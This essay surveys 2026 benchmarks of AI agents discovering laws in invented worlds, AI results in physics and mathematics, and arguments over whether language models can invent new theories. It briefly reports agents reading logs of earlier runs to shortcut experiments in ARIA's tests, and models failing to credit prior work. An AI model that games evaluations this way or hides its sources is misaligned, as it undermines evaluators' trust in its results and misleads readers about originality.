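Altered textbook laws still look a lot like the originals. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried less familiar rules. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five rules, which differ completely from Earth's, and three to six instruments for the agent to use. ARIA keeps the rules secret so they don't end up in later models' training data.

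The agent, called Albert, consists of a language model playing five roles:

- The Explorer uses the instruments to make some first observations.
- The Theorist reads the records and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with experiments to test them.
- The Director chooses which hypothesis to test, or decides that the theory is complete and submits it.
- The Technician carries out the chosen experiment without changing the plan.
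- The Chronicler summarises old records when they become too long for the model to take in at once.

The Explorer runs only once, and the other roles repeat for up to 24 hours. If Albert hasn't finished by then, the Director submits the best theory so far. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, then count how many of the rules the theory contains, and people have checked many of the results.

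| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All 5 rules | 2 rules |
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Physics, ecology and genetics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

GPT-5.5 therefore found at most about 18 of roughly 25 rules. In physics, ecology and genetics, there were some rules that no model found.

Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. They gave no credit for a partly correct rule and subtracted nothing for a false one. A theory with three true rules and two false ones therefore scores the same as one with only the three true rules, even though it would be much less useful to a scientist, who wouldn't know which two to ignore.

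Scores rose considerably in the six months before the June 2026 report. The oldest model in the comparison was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. ARIA plans to add other companies' models, but its published results stop at GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so they don't show how well GPT-6 Astra would do.

In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of repeating the experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are useful evidence and nobody had told the agents to ignore them. But using the logs made the runs useless as independent tests, so they blocked access to the files. In the web version of ARIA's report, they also worry that if language models help design the worlds, the rules may happen to be ones that language models find easy.

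ARIA also tested whether code helps, using a different task in which the agent looks for the best mixture of 40 compounds. As in NewtonBench, being able to run code brought little automatic benefit. GPT-5.4 usually wrote short programs to check promising mixtures, and used about 35 experiments per run. Gemini 3.1 wrote elaborate search programs and used about 159. Gemini found better mixtures on average, but lost points for each experiment after the first 15.

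### Accurate predictions and wrong explanations

An agent can predict what happens in an invented world without understanding why, so *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) scores predictions and explanations separately. It tests agents in 22 worlds of moving particles. In some, the force fades unusually quickly with distance or reverses direction over time, and others have invisible particles or extra dimensions. The agent launches its own particles, watches their paths, and submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. To pass, the program's error must be below 10%, and the explanation must score at least nine out of ten from a language model using a human-written marking scheme.

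| Model | Passed on one attempt | Passed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave slightly better explanations. GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving after four rounds of experiments, but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues think the model tends to choose a type of law early and then adjust the numbers in it. Both models did better with experiments they had chosen than with random ones.

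The agents failed most consistently in worlds with something hidden, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension. Guessing that invisible particles exist is like Le Verrier's guess that an unseen planet existed, so the agents were already struggling with a smaller kind of guess than general relativity required.

Newer models do better at finding altered formulas, but part of their scores may come from recalling the originals. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) modified published formulas from 118 current research problems and let models query a simulator for each one. GPT-6 scored 72.5% for finding the structure of the hidden law, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%. A model gets half marks for submitting the published formula without any of the new terms, so GPT-6 must have found many of those terms. Claude Opus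 5.5's score is less impressive than it looks, because the model could reproduce 44% of the published formulas from the variable names alone.

Huang and colleagues also looked at the laws that models considered before submitting their answers. The weaker models came up with laws as good as those of the leading models, but submitted worse ones. Choosing well among candidate theories seems to be a separate skill from thinking of them.

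### Noticing that something is wrong

In all these tests the agent knows there is something to discover. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this hint in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They put 12 models in a simulated room called LongChang, with some balls and boxes, and invited them to explore. The models could push, throw and carry the objects, and build instruments such as a pendulum. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one law of physics was different. For example, two balls might rise into the air whenever they came close together. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the altered law correctly and the model's experiments supported all its claims.

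GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in seven of its 42 runs (16.7%). The other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 also stated the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but never passed the check on evidence. The judge was an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the two OpenAI models in the test passed that check more often than the others. The judge may have favored reports written in a familiar style.

In one scene, an unseen force drove a red ball north, but any push or throw switched the force off for ten units of time. GPT-6 Astra was holding a blue ball when the red one started to move. It postponed its planned collision, measured the delay, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement but kept to its original plan.

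GPT-6 Astra was also good at designing a decisive experiment. In another scene, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. They might have swapped colours, or each might have flipped to the opposite colour, and a collision between red and blue looks the same either way. So GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls. Flipping would have turned both blue, but they stayed red, so the rule was swapping.

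When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be different and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 didn't help, because the model usually stopped after about 40. When it couldn't build instruments, its discovery rate fell to 4.8%.

The remaining scene had ordinary physics, to catch models that report anomalies where there are none. The judge rejected 36% of all the models' reports on this scene for claiming a false anomaly or giving an unsupported explanation, but none of GPT-6 Astra's.

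### Replacing a theory that used to work

A test in *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a change of theory. The agent first learns a theory that every visible object is a separate thing working at its own rate. This theory is exactly right for the first few examples, but then fails in all five parts of the world, and each failure has a plausible local explanation. The real explanation is that several visible objects can be a single hidden individual, which acts through each of them in turn. Ancient astronomers had to make a similar correction when they realised that the morning star and the evening star were both Venus.

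Nothing in the invented world names the hidden individuals, so the agent has to think of them itself. The 11 models in the main comparison rejected the old assumption in 46% of such episodes on average, but none proposed the hidden individuals or redescribed the world in terms of them. Physicists were in a similar position in the early 1920s, when they knew Bohr's orbits failed for helium but had nothing to replace them with.

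When Li and colleagues then explained the hidden law to the models in general terms, the models requested three times as many interventions but made only about one more of the 18 possible findings. At the end of each episode, the agent had to predict three instrument readings after a change it had never seen. No system got all three right within its 200 actions, although a prepared script needed only 39 actions to collect the necessary readings and commit to a prediction.

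Li and colleagues also tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, using each developer's agent software. These two models made discoveries in more parts of the world, and one of them redescribed the variables without the explanation. When 600 actions were allowed, one system made a single exact prediction, but only after Li and colleagues had explained the law and arranged the relevant evidence. The results for these two models are less certain than those for the other 11 because they come from only a few episodes.

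### What the designers supply

Wiemann and colleagues object that the designers of tests like NewtonBench have already settled most of the problem. Scientists often have to work out which variables matter before they can look for a formula. The newer tests leave more of this to the agent, but none leaves all of it.

| Test | What the designers supply | What the agent has to find |
|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench | The variables, and the task of finding a law that connects them | The formula |
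| Albert | Three to six instruments | About five rules |
| DiscoverPhysics | Particles to launch, and a warning that physics may be different | The force, and anything hidden |
| LongChang | Objects, ways to handle them, and parts for building instruments | That something is odd, and then the law |
| ULTRADISCOVERY | Instruments, and a theory that later fails | The hidden individuals and their rules |

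Most of the hidden laws also have no deeper explanation. There is no reason why gravity in the worked example falls off as r^1.5, so an agent that finds the formula has found an empirical law and has no theory left to discover. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their laws are physically implausible. Under the altered law of gravity, a body would attract something with no mass. An agent that reasoned from general principles, as Einstein did, might do worse in such a world than one that only fitted the data. ULTRADISCOVERY is better in this respect, because one idea explains five anomalies.

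The agents can also do many experiments with almost no effort, and their instruments can always collect the data they need to find the answer. Einstein had neither advantage when he developed general relativity, so even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show that an AI could have discovered the theory.

Finally, somebody has to program each world, so its rules must use mathematics that people already have. Tensor calculus and matrices also existed before physicists needed them, which makes this less of a limitation, but somebody still had to find or recognise the right mathematics. NewtonBench doesn't require this, because its laws use only 14 common operations, from addition to the arctangent.

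## What has AI contributed to physics and mathematics so far?

In real research, AI has now found many things that nobody knew, whereas the designers of an invented world already know the laws that the agents are looking for. In mathematics, it has settled several of the most famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In physics, it has produced a new formula for particle collisions, measured some forces that theorists had got slightly wrong, and proved that a theory from 1954 makes mathematical sense. People posed all of these problems, and none of the answers is a new theory of nature.

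### A formula for gluon collisions

Gluons carry the strong nuclear force, which holds protons together. To predict the outcome of a gluon collision, physicists calculate a scattering amplitude for each possible outcome, a number that determines how likely it is. The textbook method is to draw a diagram of every way the gluons could interact, work out a term for each diagram, and add up the terms. The number of diagrams grows very quickly as more gluons are involved, even without counting diagrams that contain closed loops.

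| Gluons involved | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams | 4 | 25 | 220 | 2,485 | 34,300 |

Nearly all the terms in these sums cancel, so a short formula can replace thousands of diagrams. A gluon can spin either of two ways around its direction of motion. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor guessed a one-line formula that works for any number of gluons when exactly two spin the opposite way to the rest. According to the standard argument, the amplitude is zero when only one gluon spins the opposite way.

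Alfredo Guevara, Alex Lupsasca, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger found that this argument fails if the gluons' momenta line up in a particular way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes how they and the company's models got from there to a formula:

- The physicists chose the problem and calculated the amplitude by hand for up to six gluons, which gave very long expressions.
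- GPT-5.2 simplified the expressions, noticed a pattern, and proposed a formula for any number of gluons.
- An internal OpenAI model worked on the problem for about 12 hours and proved the formula.
- The physicists checked it with a standard method that builds large amplitudes out of smaller ones.

Lupsasca also works for OpenAI, so this wasn't an independent test of the model, but anyone can check the formula. The collaboration later found similar amplitudes for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, as Hugging Face's *physics-intern* mentions.

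GPT-5.2 guessed a simple formula that fitted the known cases, roughly as Parke and Taylor had done and as Planck did in October 1900. Unlike Planck's formula, which didn't follow from any theory of his time, this one follows from the accepted theory of gluons, which is why another model could prove it. The special alignment can't occur among real gluons in a universe with only one dimension of time, so no particle collider can test the result. Its value is in what theorists can learn from it about the structure of their equations. Shalyt and colleagues put formulas of this kind in category B, new equations or laws.

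### Forces in a dusty plasma

In 2025, a neural network came closer to a new law of nature because its data came from a laboratory experiment on dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it, as in Saturn's rings. Wentao Yu, Eslam Abdelaleem, Ilya Nemenman and Justin Burton of Emory University suspended plastic particles in a plasma and tracked them in three dimensions with a laser and a high-speed camera.

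They designed the network much as Cranmer and colleagues designed theirs for gravity. One part learned the force between two particles, another the force from the surroundings, and a third the drag from the gas. They did not assume that two particles push on each other equally. Charged gas flows past each particle and leaves a wake behind it, which can attract the next particle downstream, while the downstream particle still repels the one in front. (Newton's third law survives, because the flowing gas carries away the difference.)

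The network accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the particles' accelerations. The physicists also used it to estimate each particle's mass in two independent ways, and the estimates agreed. A particle's charge turned out not to be proportional to its width, and the distance over which the force fades turned out to depend on the particle's size. Theorists had commonly assumed otherwise in both cases.

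This belongs in category B too. People did the experiment, divided the forces into three kinds and interpreted the results, while the network found the shapes of the forces. The physicists learned something new about real matter, but they didn't need a new principle to explain it.

### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

The most important theoretical result of autumn 2026 concerns a theory that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down in 1954. Versions of it describe every force except gravity. Physicists have used it successfully for decades, but only with approximations and computer simulations. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026), a physicist's blog post, explains that nobody had shown that the exact theory satisfies a consistent set of axioms.

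A quantum field fluctuates at every scale, however small, and this can make calculations give infinite answers. Physicists often avoid the infinities by calculating on a grid of points and then making the grid finer. To prove that the theory exists, someone has to show that the answers approach definite values as the spacing shrinks to zero. The resulting theory must also meet basic requirements, such as agreeing with special relativity and never giving a negative probability.

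OpenAI announced in late October that one of its models had proved this. 张 reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long. OpenAI sent it to David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, and Gross formed a committee of five to check it. The proof includes a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Lean can't check whether a proof's starting definitions mean what physicists think they mean. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that its theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on.

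Proving existence is the first part of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The second part, showing that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero, is still open. 4gravitons says few people had worked on the existence problem because it seemed very hard and not urgent. Physicists had assumed the theory made sense, and their predictions stay the same now that they know it does. In the scheme of Shalyt and colleagues, the existence proof is a new solution (category A) within a framework that people built.

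### Other results of autumn 2026

In September, an unreleased OpenAI model solved another Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids. It proved that a flow that starts smooth can speed up without limit in a finite time. The work took days, and the announcement set off a dispute with rival researchers over credit, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says AI solved one of math’s hardest problems in days* (2026).

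AI agents also settled an old question about percolation, a model that physicists use for processes such as water seeping through rock. In the model, each link in an infinite grid is open with a fixed probability. Below a critical probability, the open links form only finite clusters, and above it one cluster is infinite. Mathematicians had already shown that there is no infinite cluster exactly at the critical probability in two dimensions, and in eleven or more. The agents proved this for all dimensions from two up.

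Anthropic's Claude has extended a particle-physics calculation to nine loops, meaning nine successive levels of quantum correction. Chandra and colleagues cite this as an example of an agent solving a mathematically well-defined physics problem by itself. According to 张, Anthropic has also announced that Claude solved an open problem about black holes.

Some well-known physicists now rely on these models in their research. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers, according to Kagan-Kans. Giorgio Parisi, who won a Nobel Prize in 2021, co-wrote another paper that Chandra and colleagues list as expert work done with agents. It proves an identity about jamming, which is how loose grains lock into a solid.

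### The 49 problems out of 50

In November 2026, newspapers in several countries reported that an OpenAI agent had solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems. One of these reports, Estadão's *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo*, is a Portuguese version of a New York Times article. The figure comes from TheoPhysEval, a test by Chandra and colleagues, who ran five agents with and without web access.

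| Agent | Solved with the web | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each condition, so differences of a few problems may be chance. The agents did almost as well without the web, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. The team concludes that the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. They also can't rule out that some answers leaked, because a few contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

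One problem is to calculate when a certain kind of black hole in a four-dimensional model universe starts to return the information that fell into it. A published paper had already solved the five-dimensional version. A solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions, and solve them numerically without errors at the end points. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. Gemini and GLM both used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

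Kagan-Kans writes that GPT-6 Astra initially scored nearly 90%. When the model was shown the human solutions to the problems it had supposedly got wrong, its responses attributed the mistakes to the humans. The experts checked again and concluded that the human solutions were wrong in all but one case.

GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. Of all the problems, it is the most like scientific discovery, because the agent must find the differential equation that produced a given curve. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a researcher working out the physics behind slightly imprecise data. But the answer also depends on a play on words in the question, so the agents' failure is weak evidence that they can't do this kind of work.

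### Twelve real errors in 250

Other tests seemed to show that AI was still poor at physics. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32%. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did no better.

Sous and other physicists, mostly at Yale, checked whether the tests were at fault. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), they had specialists review six tests and sort the apparent errors into three kinds: mistakes by the model, mistakes by the grading software, and faults in the question or its official answer. Their best-known result, as reported in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), is that only 12 of 250 answers marked wrong contained real physics errors by the model.

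In one problem, three balls tied together with a rope support a fourth. The model gave the tension in the rope as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The official answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading software compared the written expressions and gave the model no marks.

Three of the six tests used questions from public sources. On these, the reviewers blamed the model for only four of 152 apparent errors. If the total of 12 in 250 is right, they blamed it for eight of the 98 apparent errors on the three tests written by experts. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores on the expert-written tests before and after the corrections.

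| Test | Original score | Corrected score | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3% | 78.7% | 116 of 202 |
| CMT-Benchmark (theory of solids and liquids) | 61.0% | 87.2% | 49 of 50 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 54 of 70 |

The figure of 12 in 250, or about 5%, is the share of suspected errors that were real, not an overall error rate. For four of the tests, the reviewers looked only at questions on which every one of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts had been marked wrong, so they left out those it missed only sometimes. After the corrections, the model still got between an eighth and a fifth of the expert-written questions wrong on average.

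The two CritPt scores also come from different sets of questions. Ansari and colleagues didn't have the official answers, so they worked out their own. Using these answers, the model scored 82.6% on the 56 questions they reviewed, before they changed any wording. Most of the increase therefore came from the grading and the answers rather than from clearer questions.

Together with TheoPhysEval, this is strong evidence that the best models can answer nearly any physics question that has a definite answer and that an expert could solve in a day or so. Hard calculations no longer prevent AI from finding a theory like general relativity. Given Einstein's equations, GPT-6 Astra could probably have calculated the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit.

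### Erdős's unit distances

AI has gone further in mathematics, so its results there are a better place to look for new ideas. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a large square grid with a spacing of 1, each point has four others at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. Shrinking the grid so that a longer step between points equals one unit gives more pairs.

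| Step that counts as one unit | Points at that distance from each point | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | About 2n |
| √5 | 8 | About 4n |
| √65 | 16 | About 8n |
| √1105 | 32 | About 16n |

A step of length √5 goes one space along one direction of the grid and two along the other, because 1² + 2² = 5, and there are eight such steps. The next two squared distances are 5 × 13 and 5 × 13 × 17. Each extra prime doubles the number of steps, but only primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 work. Each new one is larger than the last, so the grid has to become enormous to fit the steps. The number of pairs per point grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, even n^0.001. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could do essentially better.

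In May 2026 an OpenAI model proved him wrong. Its construction starts from the fact that a point (a, b) on the grid can represent the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and choosing between such factors is what produces the extra steps. The disproof uses much larger number systems instead:

- In a larger system, one small prime can split into many pairs of factors, and each pair doubles the number of steps. There is no need for ever larger primes.
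- The number of points also has to increase with the size of the system, but only by a roughly fixed factor each time.
- Suppose that each increase in size doubled the steps and multiplied the points by 1,000. After d increases there would be 2^d steps from each point and n = 1,000^d points. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point would have about n^0.1 partners, which is far more than Erdős thought possible for large n. (The real power is smaller.)

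This requires an infinite sequence of larger and larger number systems whose numbers stay packed closely enough together. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 that such sequences exist, while working on a question unrelated to points in a plane.

Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and several other mathematicians published a paper of remarks on the disproof the same month. 张 reports that the computer scientist Mullainathan calls the disproof a real conceptual advance. He thinks the model did not find the answer by brute-force search and that it introduced some small new abstractions. But he adds that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, whereas Einstein's breakthroughs seemed to come from nowhere.

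### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one straight line, which would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the error can't be more than about 550 at a million, or about √x × ln x / 25 for larger numbers x.

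Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026. Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026) describes the hypothesis as perhaps the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. A computer has checked the proof, which has about 17 million lines of code, according to 张. Reading it at one line per second would take more than six months.

张 reports that independent researchers and the Lean community have confirmed the result, though some critics complained that Anthropic announced it hastily and that the text was hard to follow. The computer check settles whether the hypothesis is true, but not which of the proof's ideas are new. Mathematicians have had only about two weeks to work that out.

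These are only the best-known cases. In October, OpenAI published 372 results that solve or make substantial progress on open problems, nearly all of which it says came from one agent given one prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that later that month OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how slow every method for solving certain logic puzzles must be. Chandra and colleagues mention that some people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal training in mathematics.

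### Whether AI only recombines known ideas

A common objection is that AI can only recombine ideas it has read, so the table sorts the main results by what the AI contributed. Shalyt and colleagues say their categories also apply to mathematics, where a single formula for π would be in category A and a framework that unifies many such formulas would be in category C. The table places the mathematical results by that rule.

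| Result | Who posed the question | What the AI supplied | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gluon amplitude | The physicists who wrote the paper | A general formula and its proof | B |
| Dusty plasma | The Emory physicists | The shapes of the forces | B |
| Yang–Mills existence | Mathematical physicists, over decades | A proof | A |
| Unit distances | Erdős, 1946 | A construction and a proof | A |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, 1859 | A proof, with Alpöge | A |

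Nobody had the gluon formula or the proofs before, so these results refute the objection if it means that AI can't produce knowledge beyond its training data.

If "only recombination" means combining existing tools in new ways, it describes the Erdős disproof quite well, but it also describes a lot of human discovery. Heisenberg's multiplication rule was already familiar to mathematicians, and Einstein used geometry from a 1901 article. Both halves of the Erdős disproof had been available since 1964, yet no mathematician put them together for more than sixty years, so the word "only" seems to understate the achievement.

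The Riemann proof may well contain an idea that was not in the literature, because mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years. It is the best candidate among AI's results so far, but mathematicians will have to study the proof in detail to know whether the idea is new.

AI proofs can also seem more original than they are, because models often fail to credit earlier work and a reader who doesn't recognise an old idea may take it for a new one. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems in mathematics, had 30 experts grade solutions from five systems. The best system solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven. But the experts found that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. The missing credit in the Yang–Mills proof is another example.

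None of these results has so far introduced a concept that changes which questions people ask, as curved spacetime did for gravity and the wave function did for atoms. The abstractions in the Erdős disproof are small by comparison, as Mullainathan says, and they helped answer a question that Erdős had already stated exactly. So the claim that AI only recombines known ideas is wrong about what AI can prove, but it is still roughly right about concepts in physics.

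### A theorem and a theory of nature

A theorem follows from a set of axioms, and a computer can check each step of the proof. A theory of nature also needs axioms that describe the world, and no proof can establish that they do. Newpost quotes Marcela Carena, head of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, as saying that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe nature.

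When Yang and Mills published their theory in 1954, it seemed to require particles with charge but no mass, which nobody had ever seen. Wolfgang Pauli had found similar equations earlier but decided not to publish them because of this problem, according to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026). A proof in 1954 that the theory was mathematically sound would not have explained why nobody had seen these particles. Physicists later found that some of them gain mass from the Higgs field, and that others, called gluons, never escape from inside larger particles such as protons.

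Mathematics also doesn't determine which version of the theory is right. The strong force acts on a kind of charge called colour, and physicists can write Yang–Mills equations for two or more colours. Experiments determine how many there are. When an electron meets its antiparticle at moderate energies, the two can turn into quarks or into a pair of muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. The theory predicts that quarks will appear about 2/3 × N times as often as muons, where N is the number of colours. Three colours give a ratio of 2 and four give 2.67. Experimenters measure a little over 2, and small known corrections account for the excess.

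According to OpenAI's theorem, the Navier–Stokes equations allow a fluid to reach unlimited speeds. Water can't reach such speeds, because it consists of molecules, while the equations treat it as continuous. The theorem is about the equations, and if anything it shows where they stop describing water.

OpenAI's October announcement covered more than Yang–Mills theory. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in California, says that the material also covers the full theory of quarks and gluons and "completions of the Standard Model". According to DoNews, one of these is a unified theory that would describe the known particles down to extremely small distances. The committee released this material on 25 November but has not yet assessed it. If the proof is correct, it will show that at least one consistent theory of this kind exists.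 Physicists would still have to derive something measurable from the theory to find out whether it describes our universe.

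## Are there reasons why current AI could not invent such a theory?

AI can now prove hard theorems and solve most physics problems that have a definite answer, but it hasn't yet introduced a new physical concept. Some researchers think language models lack an ability needed to do this, while others expect better training and larger searches to be enough. Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* makes the most detailed argument for a missing ability. It identifies real weaknesses, but there are good objections to each of its premises, and it doesn't show that AI could never invent a theory like general relativity.

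### Why Zahavy thinks language models can't jump

The "jump" comes from a letter that Einstein wrote to his friend Maurice Solovine. Einstein drew discovery as a cycle. A scientist starts from sense experience, jumps to a set of axioms, deduces consequences from them, and compares the consequences with experience. Zahavy argues that language models can't make the jump to the axioms of general relativity, for three reasons:

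- Induction could not have produced the axioms, because there were almost no data against Newton's theory.
- Deduction could not have produced them either, because it has to start from axioms.
- Einstein reached the principle of equivalence by imagining what a person in an accelerating box would experience. Language models have only processed symbols, so they have no physical experience to imagine with.

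He concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump, although he limits the argument to the physical sciences. He concedes that a model given Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive the theory. By trying different subsets of the assumptions, it might even have caught the mistake about static gravitational fields that delayed Einstein by two years.

### How much was wrong with Newton's theory

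A neural network learns by changing its settings to reduce its errors, so it learns little when the errors are already close to zero. Mercury travels about 538 million arcseconds around the Sun in a century, and Newton's theory was off by 43 arcseconds. Zahavy is right that such a small error would barely have changed the theory of gravity in a program trained to predict the planets' motion.

But Newton's theory also had a problem that could be found without new data. In his theory gravity acts instantly, whereas special relativity doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI searching the scientific literature for inconsistencies could plausibly find a contradiction like this, much as existing systems find bugs in code, but he replies that finding an error is different from fixing it. He also expects language models to have trouble picking out this particular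 problem, because no observation required replacing Newton's theory.

Adam Brown, a physicist who leads a Google DeepMind team working on science and reasoning, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in July 2026 how far a physicist could get from the contradiction alone. The law for the force between electric charges has the same form as Newton's law of gravity and the same flaw. Maxwell's equations fix the flaw by adding magnetic forces between moving charges. The obvious next step is to copy Maxwell's equations with masses in place of charges, but then masses would repel each other, as like charges do.

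An AI could therefore have noticed the problem, tried the obvious solution and found out why it fails, all by deduction. It would still have had to decide that the problem was worth years of work. Most physicists of the time knew about the contradiction and were satisfied with small repairs to Newton's theory.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Zahavy suspects that an AI built to reduce errors would have explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by adding an unseen planet. Astronomers reasonably did the same, because this method had recently led them to Neptune.

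Le Verrier had decades of observations showing how far Uranus strayed from its predicted path and when. From these he worked out roughly where in the sky the unseen planet had to be. His orbit for Neptune was about 20% too large, but his predicted direction was right to within one degree, which was close enough for the observers in Berlin to find the planet.

In 1859, Le Verrier reported that Mercury's perihelion was moving faster than Newton's theory predicted. He proposed that a planet or a group of small bodies closer to the Sun was pulling on Mercury. Astronomers named the proposed planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades, especially during eclipses.

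A planet is a very flexible explanation because six numbers describe its orbit and position, and a seventh gives its mass. The movement of Mercury's perihelion was essentially one number, so many combinations of orbit and mass for Vulcan could account for it. Vulcan would need about 1.2 times Mercury's mass at half of Mercury's distance from the Sun, or about four times Mercury's mass at a third of the distance.

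General relativity has no parameter that could be adjusted to fit Mercury's orbit. Newton's constant G is a free parameter in both theories, but physicists had already measured it, along with the speed of light. Einstein added another parameter, the cosmological constant, in 1917, but its effect on Mercury is far too small to notice. The table compares these explanations with Hall's small change to Newton's law, giving the extra movement of each planet's perihelion in arcseconds per century.

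| Explanation | Numbers to adjust | Mercury | Venus | Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan at half of Mercury's distance | 7 | 43 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Vulcan at a third of Mercury's distance | 7 | 43 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Hall's law | 1 | 43 | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| General relativity | 0 | 43 | 8.6 | 3.8 |

All four explanations fit Mercury, but they make very different predictions for Venus and Earth. Modern measurements agree with general relativity. Nineteenth-century astronomers couldn't have used Venus to decide between them, because its orbit is so close to a circle that its perihelion is hard to locate. But they could look for Vulcan, and a planet heavier than Mercury should have been visible.

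An AI that proposed the planet Vulcan in 1859 to explain Mercury's orbit would have been reasoning well. It would have been harder to recognise, after years of failed searches, that Newton's law of gravity might be wrong. Counting each theory's adjustable numbers would have helped an AI compare Vulcan with general relativity, but only after somebody had thought of general relativity.

### Discovery as compression

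Zahavy directs his argument about data mainly at the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2008 proposal that scientists look for the shortest program that reproduces their observations. Schmidhuber also explained the pleasure of discovery as the feeling of complicated observations quickly becoming simpler.

An astronomer might record once a year, for a century, how far Mercury's perihelion has moved ahead of Newton's prediction. Rounded to whole arcseconds, the entries run from 0 to 43, so each fits in six bits and a hundred take 600 bits. The rule "add 0.43 arcseconds a year" reproduces the whole list from one short number. General relativity would reproduce it too, but a program that derived the orbit from the field equations would probably take thousands of bits. If these were the only data, a program searching for the shortest description would choose the rule.

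General relativity becomes the better compression when the data also include the bending of starlight, the slowing of clocks near heavy bodies and the expansion of the universe. But none of these were in the data when Einstein began. So Shalyt and colleagues can reasonably use compression to judge a finished theory, even if it would have been a poor guide for finding general relativity.

Zahavy argues that the simplicity of Einstein's theory was visible only afterwards. Einstein worked through wrong equations and unfamiliar geometry, so his theory became more complicated before it became simpler. A program that always chose the shortest description would have abandoned the theory while it was still getting more complicated. This answers the possible objection that Einstein was compressing theories, not data, when he combined gravity and inertia into one idea.

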